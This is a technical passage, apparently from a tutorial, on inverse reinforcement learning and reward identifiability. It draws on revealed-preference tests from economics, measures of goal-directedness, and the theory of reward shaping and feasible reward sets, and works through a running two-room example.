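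$$\min_\pi \; \max_r \left[ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\big(\mu_E(s,a) - \mu^\pi(s,a)\big) - \psi(r) \right] - \lambda H(\pi).$$

The maximum over rewards depends on the policy only through the difference between the two occupancy measures. It therefore measures how far apart they are, and the choice of $\psi$ determines which notion of distance it uses. The proof relies on a minimax theorem, which allows optimising over the policy and the reward in either order because the problem is convex in the occupancies and concave in the reward.

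| Penalty on rewards | Distance minimised |
|---|---|
| None | Zero if the occupancies are equal, infinite otherwise |
| Half the sum of squared rewards | Half the squared Euclidean distance between occupancies |
| Forbids all but weighted sums of features with weights of length at most one | Euclidean distance between feature totals |
| Forbids all but weighted averages of features | Largest shortfall in any one feature |

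In the second row, if $d$ is the difference in occupancies, the reward that maximises $r \cdot d - \tfrac12 \lVert r \rVert^2$ is $r = d$, and the maximum is $\tfrac12 \lVert d \rVert^2$. The third row corresponds to Abbeel and Ng's method and the fourth to Syed and Schapire's, except that Ho and Ermon add the entropy bonus.

With no penalty, the learner copies the demonstrator's occupancies exactly. Ho and Ermon note that this is impractical with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every action missing from the data. Restricting rewards to a few features avoids this problem but may leave out what matters to the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon propose a penalty that adapts to the data and makes the distance equal to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how well an ideal classifier could tell the two sets of behaviour apart. In practice, they train one neural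 network as the classifier and another as the policy, which learns to produce behaviour that the classifier can't distinguish from the demonstrator's.

They tested this method on nine simulated control tasks. On the larger ones, which included walking robots, it almost always achieved at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On a four-legged robot, both methods based on a fixed set of features did worse than choosing actions at random.

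The proof that training on the inferred reward reproduces the matched policy depends on the entropy bonus, which gives each reward exactly one optimal policy. Without the bonus, the matched policy is still optimal, but many others may be too. In the three-option example, exact matching leads to a weight of zero, and an exactly optimal agent trained on that reward could choose any option. Similarly, when imitation succeeds completely, the classifier gives every state and action the same score, and this constant reward makes all policies equally good.

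## What the distance between observed and matched behaviour shows

When we projected the two-room agent's behaviour onto rewards that depend only on the room, a misfit of 0.128 nats per step remained. This could be because the record is too short to show the agent's true frequencies, because the agent's choices contradict each other, or because the agent has a coherent aim that the reward family can't express. The behavioural model may also be wrong, a problem that *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses in detail.

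Sampling noise is the easiest explanation to check. Even if a reward on rooms had produced the record, the observed frequencies would differ from the true probabilities, leaving some misfit. Under standard large-sample theory, this misfit averages about $(m-d)/2n$ nats per step, where $m$ is the number of free probabilities in the policy, $d$ is the dimension of the behaviour set and $n$ is the number of steps. Here $m=2$ and $d=1$, so the average is 0.005 after 100 steps. Chance would produce a misfit of 0.128 or more in fewer than one in a million records of 100 steps, but in roughly one in nine records of ten steps.

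### Choices that no utility function explains

Economists can test for contradictory choices without choosing a family of utility functions. Suppose a shopper buys 4 apples and 2 pears when apples cost 2 and pears cost 1. Later, when apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears. Each time, the shopper spent 10 when the other basket would have cost 8. The first purchase suggests a preference for the first basket, and the second suggests the opposite.

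This is a contradiction only if the shopper prefers more to less. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a constant utility function explains any purchases, just as a reward of zero explains any policy. But a shopper who prefers more to less and passes over a cheaper basket must strictly prefer the one they bought, because they could have bought the cheaper basket and something extra. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of revealed preferences that leads back to its start and contains at least one strict preference.

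The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some increasing utility function explains them. Let $x_t$ be the basket bought at prices $p_t$. GARP holds exactly when there are numbers $u_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ such that, for every pair of purchases,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The utility function $U(x) = \min_t \left[u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)\right]$ then ranks each purchase at least as high as everything else the shopper could afford at the time. It is also continuous and concave, so assuming these properties doesn't make the test stricter. The inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers, so they are easy to check by computer.

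*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* applies the theorem to inverse reinforcement learning. That 2025 work also describes several indices of how badly a record violates GARP, and *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares others. For the shopper they give these values:

| Index | What it measures | Value for the shopper |
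|---|---|---|
| Afriat | Smallest equal percentage cut to all budgets that removes the contradictions | 20% |
| Varian | Smallest average cut when the cuts may differ | 10% |
| Houtman-Maks | Smallest share of purchases to discard | 50% |
| Money pump | Money a trader could extract from the contradiction, as a share of spending | 20% |
| Minimum cost | Cheapest set of revealed preferences to ignore, as a share of spending | 10% |

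Afriat's index is popular partly because it is easy to compute. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) notes that a binary search finds it efficiently, whereas the Varian and Houtman-Maks indices are harder to compute.

Passing the test means little if the shopper could not have failed it. If income rises so fast that each year's budget covers everything that was affordable the year before, no purchases can violate GARP. Economists therefore check how often random choices from the same budgets would fail the test.

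### Testing a population of consumers

Surveys often record each household only once, so an economist can't check whether any one household's choices are consistent. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, test whether a population of consistent households, each with its own preferences, could have produced the choices in the survey as a whole.

When two budget lines cross, part of each lies below the other. A consistent household can't choose from the lower part of both, for the same reason that the shopper's two purchases contradict each other. So if 60 per cent of households choose from the lower part of the first line, at most 40 per cent can choose from the lower part of the second.

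With more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye divide each budget into patches according to which other budgets lie above or below. They then list every consistent pattern of choices across the patches. Each pattern becomes a column of zeros and ones in a matrix $A$, and a population of consistent households is a mixture of columns. Their test statistic is the squared distance from the observed frequencies $\hat\pi$ to the nearest such mixture, multiplied by the sample size $N$:

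$$J_N = N \min_{\nu \ge 0}\, (\hat\pi - A\nu)^\top \Omega\, (\hat\pi - A\nu),$$

where $\nu$ contains the weights on the patterns and $\Omega$ determines how much each patch counts. This is a projection onto a behaviour set. The projected frequencies are unique, but the mixture that produces them is not. To judge whether the distance is larger than chance would explain, Kitamura and Stoye repeat the calculation on simulated samples.

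They applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999, with 26,341 observations and up to 336,467 consistent patterns in a single test. The estimated frequencies fell outside the set in 67 of 75 tests, but never significantly (the smallest p-value was 0.13). In one case, two estimated shares added up to 1.006, when the limit was 1. When two budgets are similar, the true shares often add up to just under 1, so small errors easily push the estimates over the limit.

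The lack of significant violations is only weak evidence that the households were consistent. In simulations of three different violations, each with three budgets, the test's detection rate ranged from 20 to 93 per cent with 100 households per budget and was at least 97 per cent with 1,000. The British samples had 715 to 1,509 households a year, but smaller violations would still be hard to detect.

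Comparing a smaller set with a larger one can show which assumption causes a misfit. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses the same kind of projection but allows households to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which adds columns to the matrix and enlarges the set. If frequencies fall clearly outside the original set but inside the larger one, the assumption of transitive preferences is the likely problem.

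### Splitting misfit into inconsistency and misspecification

In *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018) use a comparison of this kind to divide the misfit of a parametric utility function into two parts. They measure misfit as wasted money. For a given utility function and purchase, they find the cheapest basket that the function ranks at least as high as the one the person bought. The waste is the percentage the person would have saved by buying that basket instead. The misfit of a family of utility functions is the lowest average waste under any of its members.

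They prove that if the family contains every continuous utility function that meets some mild conditions, this misfit equals the Varian index. For any narrower family, therefore,

$$\text{misfit} = \underbrace{\text{Varian index}}_{\text{inconsistency}} + \underbrace{(\text{misfit} - \text{Varian index})}_{\text{misspecification}}.$$

Suppose an economist assumes that the shopper's utility is $a^{w} b^{1-w}$ for $a$ apples and $b$ pears. The best-fitting weight is $w = 0.5$, which makes the two baskets equally good. The shopper could have got the same utility each time by spending 8 instead of 10, so the average waste is 20 per cent. The Varian index is only 10 per cent, because under a more flexible utility function one purchase can be a 20 per cent mistake and the other correct. Half of the 20 per cent misfit is therefore due to inconsistency and half to misspecification.

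The inconsistency is the same for every family, so the member with the least total misfit also has the least misspecification. Halevy and colleagues illustrate the split between inconsistency and misspecification with two people from an earlier experiment, in which subjects divided money between two assets, only one of which would pay out. They fitted the two-parameter disappointment aversion family, which includes expected utility as a special case but also lets people weight the better outcome more or less than its probability.

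| Subject | Total misfit | Inconsistency | Misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 13.2% | 0% | 13.2% |
| 209 | 5.6% | 2.9% | 2.8% |

Subject 209 violated GARP 114 times and subject 320 never did, yet the family describes subject 209's behaviour better. An analyst who looked only at the total distance might have concluded that subject 320 was less rational.

Halevy and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 203 people, mostly undergraduates, who each chose from 22 budget lines in the first part. Ninety-two people were fully consistent, and the researchers dropped three others because they could not compute the Varian index reliably. Misspecification made up at least half of the misfit for each of the remaining 200, so the narrow family was a bigger problem than contradictory choices. But misspecification was at most 5 per cent for 136 of them, so the family was usually not far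 off.

The second part tested whether measuring misfit as wasted money gives better predictions than measuring it as the distance between predicted and actual choices. These are the two losses compared in the previous section, the suboptimality gap and the distance. A computer fitted each person's parameters both ways and immediately constructed nine pairs of portfolios that the two fitted utility functions ranked differently. Each person then chose one portfolio from each of their nine pairs.

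The money measure predicted 986 of the 1,827 choices, or 54 per cent. Halevy and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004, but this treats each person's nine choices as independent. Their comparison by person is safer. The money measure predicted at least seven of the nine choices for 61 people, and the distance did so for another 42 (p = 0.04). The money measure's advantage is modest overall, but among the 29 people whom both methods classed as giving extra weight to the better outcome, it predicted 62.5 per cent of choices.

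The split doesn't account for sampling noise. Halevy and colleagues treat every choice as exact, so a slip of the mouse can increase either part, and they call adding a random component an important next step. The split also works only if the broadest family rules out some behaviour. Under soft optimality, unrestricted rewards rule out almost nothing, so inconsistency is always zero and all the misfit counts as misspecification.

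### Scoring behaviour against random choice

Misfit alone doesn't show how much of an agent's behaviour the reward explains. An agent that acts completely at random has no misfit, because a reward of zero reproduces its behaviour under soft optimality. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score that compares the reward's predictions with random guessing. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a utility function $U$ and an agent with $k$ actions at each step, it is

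$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the soft-optimal policy for $U$ at temperature $1/\beta$. If the utility function is unknown, the analyst also maximises over a family of them.

The score is the agent's divergence from random behaviour minus its misfit, or $D(P_E, P_{\text{random}}) - D(P_E, P_*)$ in the notation used for projection. By the Pythagorean identity, the score also equals the divergence of the projected behaviour from random behaviour. The agent that chose among three options with shares of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 therefore scores less than 0.008, even though its choices are far from random.

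MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. If it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is 0.19. If it always does so, its score is 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always moves away also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the utility function predicts behaviour, and a negative $\beta$ lets it predict an agent that avoids high values.

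They prove several other properties. Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the score. An agent scores zero for any utility function it can't affect. If an agent can influence a distant outcome only through a nearer one, it scores at least as high for the nearer outcome, provided the analyst considers every utility function over each outcome. So evidence of a long-term goal should already be visible in how the agent affects nearer outcomes.

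They tested the score in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge and wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They varied the number of goal squares and computed an optimal policy each time. They scored each policy twice, once using the true reward and once using a neural network to search for the reward on squares that best predicted the policy.

| Number of goal squares along each edge | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
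|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a longer goal region, a reward for only the nearest goal squares predicted the optimal agent's behaviour better than the true reward did, because the agent always went to those squares. In the first row, the search should have found a score of at least 37.8 if the network could represent the true reward. It fell short because this kind of search can stop at a solution that isn't the best.

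The score also depends on which variables the utility function may use. If the utility function may use the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by restricting utility functions to other variables, such as the agent's location. They also warn that the score may change in a new environment, and that computing it requires running other policies in the environment and may be impractical for large problems.

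*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that goal-directedness can't be an objective property and that a measurement of it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what its abilities would allow. An agent that does its best at a task it can't fully solve can still get the top score, but the researcher has to specify the task and measure the relevant abilities separately.

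### Adding a switching cost to the two rooms

The two-room agent seems reluctant to move, and the family that adds a switching cost $c$ to the bonus $b$ for being in room 1 fits it exactly. At temperature 1, the log-odds of staying equal the difference in value between staying and switching, so

$$c + 0.9\,(V_1 - V_2) = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} = 1.386, \qquad c - 0.9\,(V_1 - V_2) = \log\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.847.$$

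Averaging the two equations gives $c = 1.12$, and subtracting them gives $V_1 - V_2 = 0.30$. The equation for the soft values then gives $b = 0.16$. The goal-directedness score rises from 0.020 nats per step under rewards on rooms alone to 0.149.

The inferred difference between the rooms has fallen from 0.45 to 0.16. When switching is free, being in room 1 at one step gives the agent no advantage in later steps, so only a large bonus can explain why it spends 60 per cent of its time there. When switching is penalised, an agent in room 1 tends to stay and collect the bonus repeatedly, so a smaller bonus is enough. An analyst who ignored the original misfit could therefore have overestimated the agent's preference for room 1 almost threefold.

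But the perfect fit doesn't establish that 0.16 is right. Suppose instead that switching carries no penalty, and that half the time the agent stays put without considering a move. The rest of the time, it chooses like a soft-optimal agent that doesn't foresee these lapses, and picks room 1 with probability 0.6. It then stays in room 1 with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.8$ and in room 2 with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. This model also fits perfectly, and the difference between the rooms is 0.45 again.

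The record can't show which account is right, but a new observation could. If a heavy door discourages the agent from moving, propping it open should reduce the staying probabilities to about 0.54 in room 1 and 0.46 in room 2. If the agent is inattentive, the probabilities should remain at 0.8 and 0.7.

### How much a good fit is worth

A good fit is stronger evidence if the family would have fitted most other behaviour badly. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang measure this in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) by fitting a model to randomly generated behaviour. They divide the model's error in each case by the error of a simple baseline, and call the average ratio the model's restrictiveness. It is 0 for a model that fits everything and 1 for a model that never improves on the baseline.

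Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to cumulative prospect theory, a leading model of how people value gambles. With only three parameters, it predicted people's average valuations of 50 lotteries almost as well as possible. But it also fitted random valuations well, as long as they followed basic rules such as preferring better odds of the larger prize, so its success with real people is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. By contrast, a model of how people play unfamiliar games fitted most random behaviour poorly and real behaviour much better. They also found that models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in restrictiveness, so counting parameters is not enough to measure it.

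For the same calculation with the two rooms, suppose each staying probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the baseline is a policy that chooses at random, and the error is squared distance with both rooms weighted equally. Rewards on rooms then have a restrictiveness of exactly 0.5. The real agent's error ratio is 0.96, so these rewards fit it much worse than they fit a typical randomly drawn policy. The family with a switching cost fits every randomly drawn policy, so its restrictiveness is zero.

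An analyst can make a flexible family more informative by specifying plausible parameter values beforehand. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, draws parameters from the range that earlier research supports instead of fitting them to new data. For valuations of lotteries, prospect theory with these parameters kept 66 per cent of the predictive success it had when fitted, and expected utility kept 85 per cent. Disappointment aversion, the family that Halevy and colleagues used, kept only 3 per cent, so almost all of its success on these data came from fitting.

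In the two-room example, the analyst could measure the switching cost $c$ separately, for instance by watching the agent move between two identical rooms. With $c$ fixed in advance, only the bonus for room 1 remains free, so the family can no longer fit every pair of staying probabilities. If it still reproduced both 0.8 and 0.7, the fit would be evidence for the switching cost.

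## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

Once the analyst has a policy inside the behaviour set, either the agent's own or its projection onto the set, the analyst must still describe that policy's feasible reward set. The shape of the feasible reward set depends on the behavioural model, even when the environment and discount factor are fixed.

### Exactly optimal agents

A deterministic policy $\pi$ is optimal if no action in any state beats the one it takes, given that the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards:

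$$r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

For a fixed policy, $V^\pi$ is a weighted sum of rewards, so these inequalities are linear in the reward. Ng and Russell derived them in 2000 for rewards that depend only on the state. The immediate rewards then cancel. Let $R$ be the list of state rewards, $P_\pi$ the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $P_a$ the same matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. The conditions become

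$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inverse matrix turns rewards into values, and the difference in front of it compares where the two actions lead.

Each inequality restricts the rewards to one side of a flat boundary through the zero reward. The rewards that satisfy every inequality form a convex cone, so multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number or adding two feasible rewards gives another feasible reward.

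Consider an agent in the two-room world that always makes for room 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its policy is optimal when

$$1.9\,r(1,\text{stay}) \ge r(1,\text{switch}) + 0.9\,r(2,\text{switch}),$$
$$9\,r(1,\text{stay}) + r(2,\text{switch}) \ge 10\,r(2,\text{stay}).$$

The upper inequality requires two steps in room 1 to be at least as good as leaving and coming straight back. The lower one requires moving to room 1 and staying there to be at least as good as staying in room 2 forever. A reward of 1 for staying in room 1 satisfies both, and so does a reward of 1,000, with or without a penalty of 50 for leaving. If the reward depends only on the room, both inequalities reduce to requiring that room 1's reward be at least as large as room 2's, so the analyst learns nothing about the size of the difference.

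Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the feasible set in a way that makes it easier to compare with soft optimality. Take any function $v$ of the state and any table of shortfalls $d(s,a)$ that are zero for the optimal actions and positive for the others. Then the reward

$$r(s,a) = v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - d(s,a)$$

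makes exactly those actions optimal, and every reward that does so has this form. Here $v(s)$ is the value of the state and $d(s,a)$ is the amount the agent would lose by taking action $a$ once. Behaviour shows which shortfalls are zero but not how large the others are. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves and one best move in each square, the analyst can choose 100 values and 300 positive shortfalls. That is 400 free numbers, as many as the reward has in the first place.

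This description assumes that the agent takes each optimal action some of the time. If it always breaks ties the same way, an action it never takes may be as good as the one it takes. Skalse and Abate show that the analyst then can't determine which policies are optimal under the true reward.

### Soft-optimal agents

A soft-optimal agent sometimes takes inferior actions, and how often it takes them reveals how inferior they are. Let $\pi$ be a policy that gives every action positive probability. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward produces $\pi$ at temperature $\lambda$ if and only if

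$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

for some function $v$ of the state. Every choice of $v$ is allowed, and each one gives a single reward, whose soft value function is $v$. Setting $v$ to zero gives the log-policy reward. Compared with the formula for exact optimality, $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s)$ has taken the place of $-d(s,a)$, so only $v$ remains free.

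One half of the proof shows that every reward behind $\pi$ has this form. If $V$ is the soft value function of such a reward, the softmax formula gives

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - V(s),$$

and solving for $r$ gives the theorem's formula with $v = V$.

The other half shows that every $v$ works. Choose any $v$ and define $r$ by the theorem's formula. Then $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$ equals $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$, and its smoothed maximum over actions is

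$$\lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)}{\lambda}\right) = v(s) + \lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = v(s).$$

So $v$ satisfies the equation for the soft value. To show that $v$ is the true soft value, let $g$ be the difference between the two. Cao and colleagues show that the smallest value of $g$ is at least $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the smallest value can't be negative. The same argument shows that the largest value can't be positive, so $g$ is zero everywhere. The softmax of the Q-function is then $\pi$, which completes the proof.

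Knowing the policy still leaves one unknown in the reward for each state. On the 100-square grid, it reduces the number of unknowns from 400 to 100, which are the values of being in each square. Cao and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to the Q-function, which adds the immediate reward to the value of future states. An agent may choose an action for its immediate reward or for the value of the states it leads to, and the policy depends only on the sum of the two.

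### Two explanations of the same record

The two-room agent stays with probability 0.8 in room 1 and 0.7 in room 2. Suppose the analyst allows every reward on rooms and actions and assumes soft optimality at temperature 1. The functions $v = (0,0)$ and $v = (2,0)$, which list the values of room 1 and room 2, give these rewards:

| Action | Reward with $v = (0,0)$ | Reward with $v = (2,0)$ |
|---|---|---|
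| Stay in room 1 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| Switch from room 1 | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Stay in room 2 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Switch from room 2 | −1.20 | −3.00 |

Both rewards produce the observed policy exactly, but they explain it differently. With $v = (0,0)$, the agent usually stays in room 1 because switching earns less immediate reward than staying. With $v = (2,0)$, switching out of room 1 earns more immediate reward than staying, but the agent usually stays because being in room 1 is worth 2 more than being in room 2.

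Now suppose "switch" stops working in room 1, so the agent remains there whichever action it chooses. Both actions then lead to the same future, so only the immediate rewards affect the choice. The agent would choose "stay" with probability 0.80 under the reward with $v = (0,0)$ and 0.40 under the reward with $v = (2,0)$.

The log-odds of choosing "stay" are $1.386 - 0.9\,(v_1 - v_2)$, and $v_1 - v_2$ can be any number, so some feasible reward predicts each probability strictly between 0 and 1. For example, the reward with a bonus of 0.16 for room 1 and a penalty of 1.12 for switching is also feasible, with $v$ equal to about $(3.87, 3.57)$. It predicts a probability of 0.75 for "stay" if the penalty still applies when the attempt to switch fails.

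The feasible set is a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. Raising $v$ by 20 in both rooms moves along one direction in this plane. It adds 2 to every reward, which doesn't affect behaviour in this environment or in any other with the same discount factor. Moving in any other direction changes the prediction for the broken switch.

### Which changes behaviour can't reveal

Skalse and colleagues classify the changes to a reward that leave an agent's policy the same. The best known is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does. The terms in $v$ in the theorem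 of Cao and colleagues are potential shaping with $\Phi = -v$, averaged over the next state.

When the reward depends on the next state, it can be redistributed over next states without changing the agent's behaviour, as long as the average reward for each action in each state stays the same. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. A reward of 100 for success and −99 for failure averages 0.5, and swapping the two rewards leaves that average unchanged. The agent chooses its action before it knows the result, so only the average affects its behaviour.

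| Change to the reward | Exactly optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Redistribution over next states | Undetectable | Undetectable |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Larger or smaller losses from inferior actions | Undetectable | Detectable |
| Any change at states the agent can't reach | Undetectable from trajectories | Undetectable from trajectories |

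For Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents, Skalse and colleagues prove that the undetectable changes to the reward are shaping, redistribution and combinations of the two. If the analyst sees only trajectories, changes at unreachable states are also undetectable, because trajectories don't show what the agent would do there. An exactly optimal agent also avoids many states it could reach. The rewards in those states can vary almost freely, as long as the rewards for actions leading there are low enough to keep the agent away.

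An analyst can detect that a reward has been rescaled only if the temperature is known. Skalse and Abate show why some sensitivity to scale is hard to avoid. If the policy varies continuously with the reward but does not change when the reward is rescaled, then shrinking any reward towards zero leaves the policy the same. By continuity, that policy must also be the policy for the zero reward, so every reward would produce the same behaviour.

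### When the ambiguity is harmless

An analyst usually wants the reward to work out something else, such as an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues treat ambiguity as harmless for a given use if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same result.

Under all three behavioural models, any reward that explains the behaviour can be used to find an optimal policy in the same environment, provided that an exactly optimal agent shows all its optimal actions. Such a reward is also guaranteed to rank every policy correctly if the agent is Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal, but not if it is exactly optimal. In the first two cases, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's value. For example, if the two-room agent starts in each room half the time, changing $v$ from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ raises every policy's value by 1.

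An exactly optimal agent reveals less. If it heads for room 1, the true reward might be 1 for staying there and 0 otherwise, which makes "always stay" better than "always switch". But the agent would behave the same way if the reward for staying in room 2 were −50 per step instead of 0, and then "always switch" would be better. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. A noisy demonstrator can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, if the analyst models the noise correctly.

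Feasible rewards can all imply something that the behaviour doesn't suggest. The two-room agent stays in room 2 on 70 per cent of its visits. But under every reward that explains the record as soft-optimal behaviour, a perfect planner in room 2 would move to room 1 and stay there. The real agent has less reason to move because it will sometimes leave room 1 again.

The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes, as in the broken switch example. Skalse and Abate prove that if rewards may depend on the next state, none of the three models guarantees that the inferred reward has the right optimal policies under new transition probabilities. Even a tiny change can matter. Suppose the chance of success in the redistribution example rises from 50 to 51 per cent. The reward of 100 for success and −99 for failure now averages 2.49, and the reverse averages −1.49. Larger numbers would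 widen the gap.

Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state would exclude this example but not shaping. Shaping also depends on the discount factor, so a reward inferred at one discount factor can give wrong predictions at another. If the two-room agent's discount factor fell to 0.5, the reward with $v = (0,0)$ would still predict staying probabilities of 0.80 and 0.70, while the reward with $v = (2,0)$ would predict 0.58 and 0.87.

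Observing the agent in a second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. With only one environment, the analyst has to restrict the reward family or use another rule to choose among the feasible rewards.

### Undetectable directions in a linear family

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, shaping causes trouble only if some change in the weights amounts to shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a test based on the curvature of the min-max loss, whose minimum gives the projected behaviour. Let $H(\theta)$ be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at weights $\theta$. They prove that two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ produce the same behaviour if and only if

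$$H(\theta)\,(\theta' - \theta) = 0.$$

The undetectable directions are therefore those in the null space of $H(\theta)$, along which the loss is constant. This null space is provably the same at every $\theta$.

Each direction $\xi$ defines a reward, $r_\xi = \xi \cdot \phi$. The curvature of the loss along $\xi$ is proportional to the average squared advantage of the agent's actions under $r_\xi$, where an action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. Because every soft-optimal policy gives every action some probability, the curvature is zero only if no action has an advantage under $r_\xi$, which means that $r_\xi$ is pure shaping. If this holds for one soft-optimal policy, it holds for all of them.

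Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for tasks with a fixed number of steps, but the discounted two-room world behaves in the same way. If room 1 pays $a$, room 2 pays $b$ and the agent starts in each room half the time, the matrix at temperature 1 is

$$H = 8.1\,p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent chooses room 1 next. Adding the same amount to $a$ and $b$ is undetectable whatever their values, and every other change is detectable.

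The matrix depends on the environment, the features and the weights, but not on the demonstrations, so an analyst can compute it before collecting any data. Its null space is the same at all weights, so computing it at weights of zero shows which weights are identifiable. The curvature in other directions varies with the weights. In the two rooms, the agent almost always chooses room 1 when $a - b = 5$, which makes the curvature about 23 times smaller than when $a = b$. The analyst then needs about 23 times as much data to estimate $a - b$ equally precisely.

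The family with a bonus for room 1 and a switching cost has no undetectable directions, so only its weights of 0.16 and 1.12 fit the record. But this uniqueness comes from assuming that staying in room 2 is worth nothing and that the switching cost is the same in both rooms. The record doesn't support either assumption over the alternatives in the feasible set.

### When rewards on states are identifiable

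If the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough to identify it up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for soft-optimal agents. Assume that some state-only reward produces the policy, and pick any reference action $a_0$. The reward is identifiable if and only if the equations

$$\sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a_0)\big]\,v(s') = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

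hold only when $v$ is constant. If a non-constant $v$ satisfied them, the agent's actions would have no effect on the expected value of $v$ at the next step. Adding the corresponding shaping to the reward would then change how much each state pays without giving the agent any reason to act differently.

In a deterministic environment, an analyst can check this condition on a graph of the states. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in one step from the same state by choosing different actions. The reward is identifiable if and only if these links connect all the states, directly or through other states. The same rule applies in a random environment if, in each state, the number of linearly independent vectors of transition probabilities across actions equals the number of possible next states.

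The two rooms pass the test because an agent in room 1 can choose to be in either room next. Therefore, only a difference of 1.54 fits a record of 0.8 and 0.2.

A grid coloured like a chessboard fails the test if the agent has to move one square at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no link joins the two colours. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 0.9 from every black one is undetectable from the agent's behaviour. Whatever the agent does, it alternates between colours, and after the start each loss cancels the discounted gain that follows it. Allowing the agent to wait on one square would link the colours and make the reward identifiable.

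A reward that is identifiable in theory may still be hard to estimate. Suppose the actions in the two rooms do what the agent intends only 55 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The rooms still pass the test, but the agent's choice of action has only a tenth as much effect on where it goes. An error of 0.1 in the estimated log-odds then causes an error of about 1.1 in the estimated difference between the rooms' rewards, compared with 0.11 when the actions always work.

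The result also depends on soft optimality. If an exactly optimal agent goes to room 1, this shows only that room 1 has at least as high a reward as room 2. If the agent's reward also depends on its actions, as the recorded two-room agent's seems to, the analyst may find a unique state-only reward that explains the projected behaviour but misrepresents what the agent wants.

### Rules for choosing one reward

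**Normalisation.** Economists often set the reward for one action to zero in every state. This fixes $v$, so it does more than set the units. If the reward for staying is zero in both rooms, the two-room record implies a reward of −2.59 for switching out of room 1 and 0.35 for switching out of room 2. The agent should then choose "stay" with probability 0.93 when the switch in room 1 breaks. If the reward for switching is zero instead, the predicted probability is 0.77. Normalisation is safe for predictions that are the same across the feasible set. For other predictions, the analyst needs a reason to believe that the chosen action has the same reward in every state.

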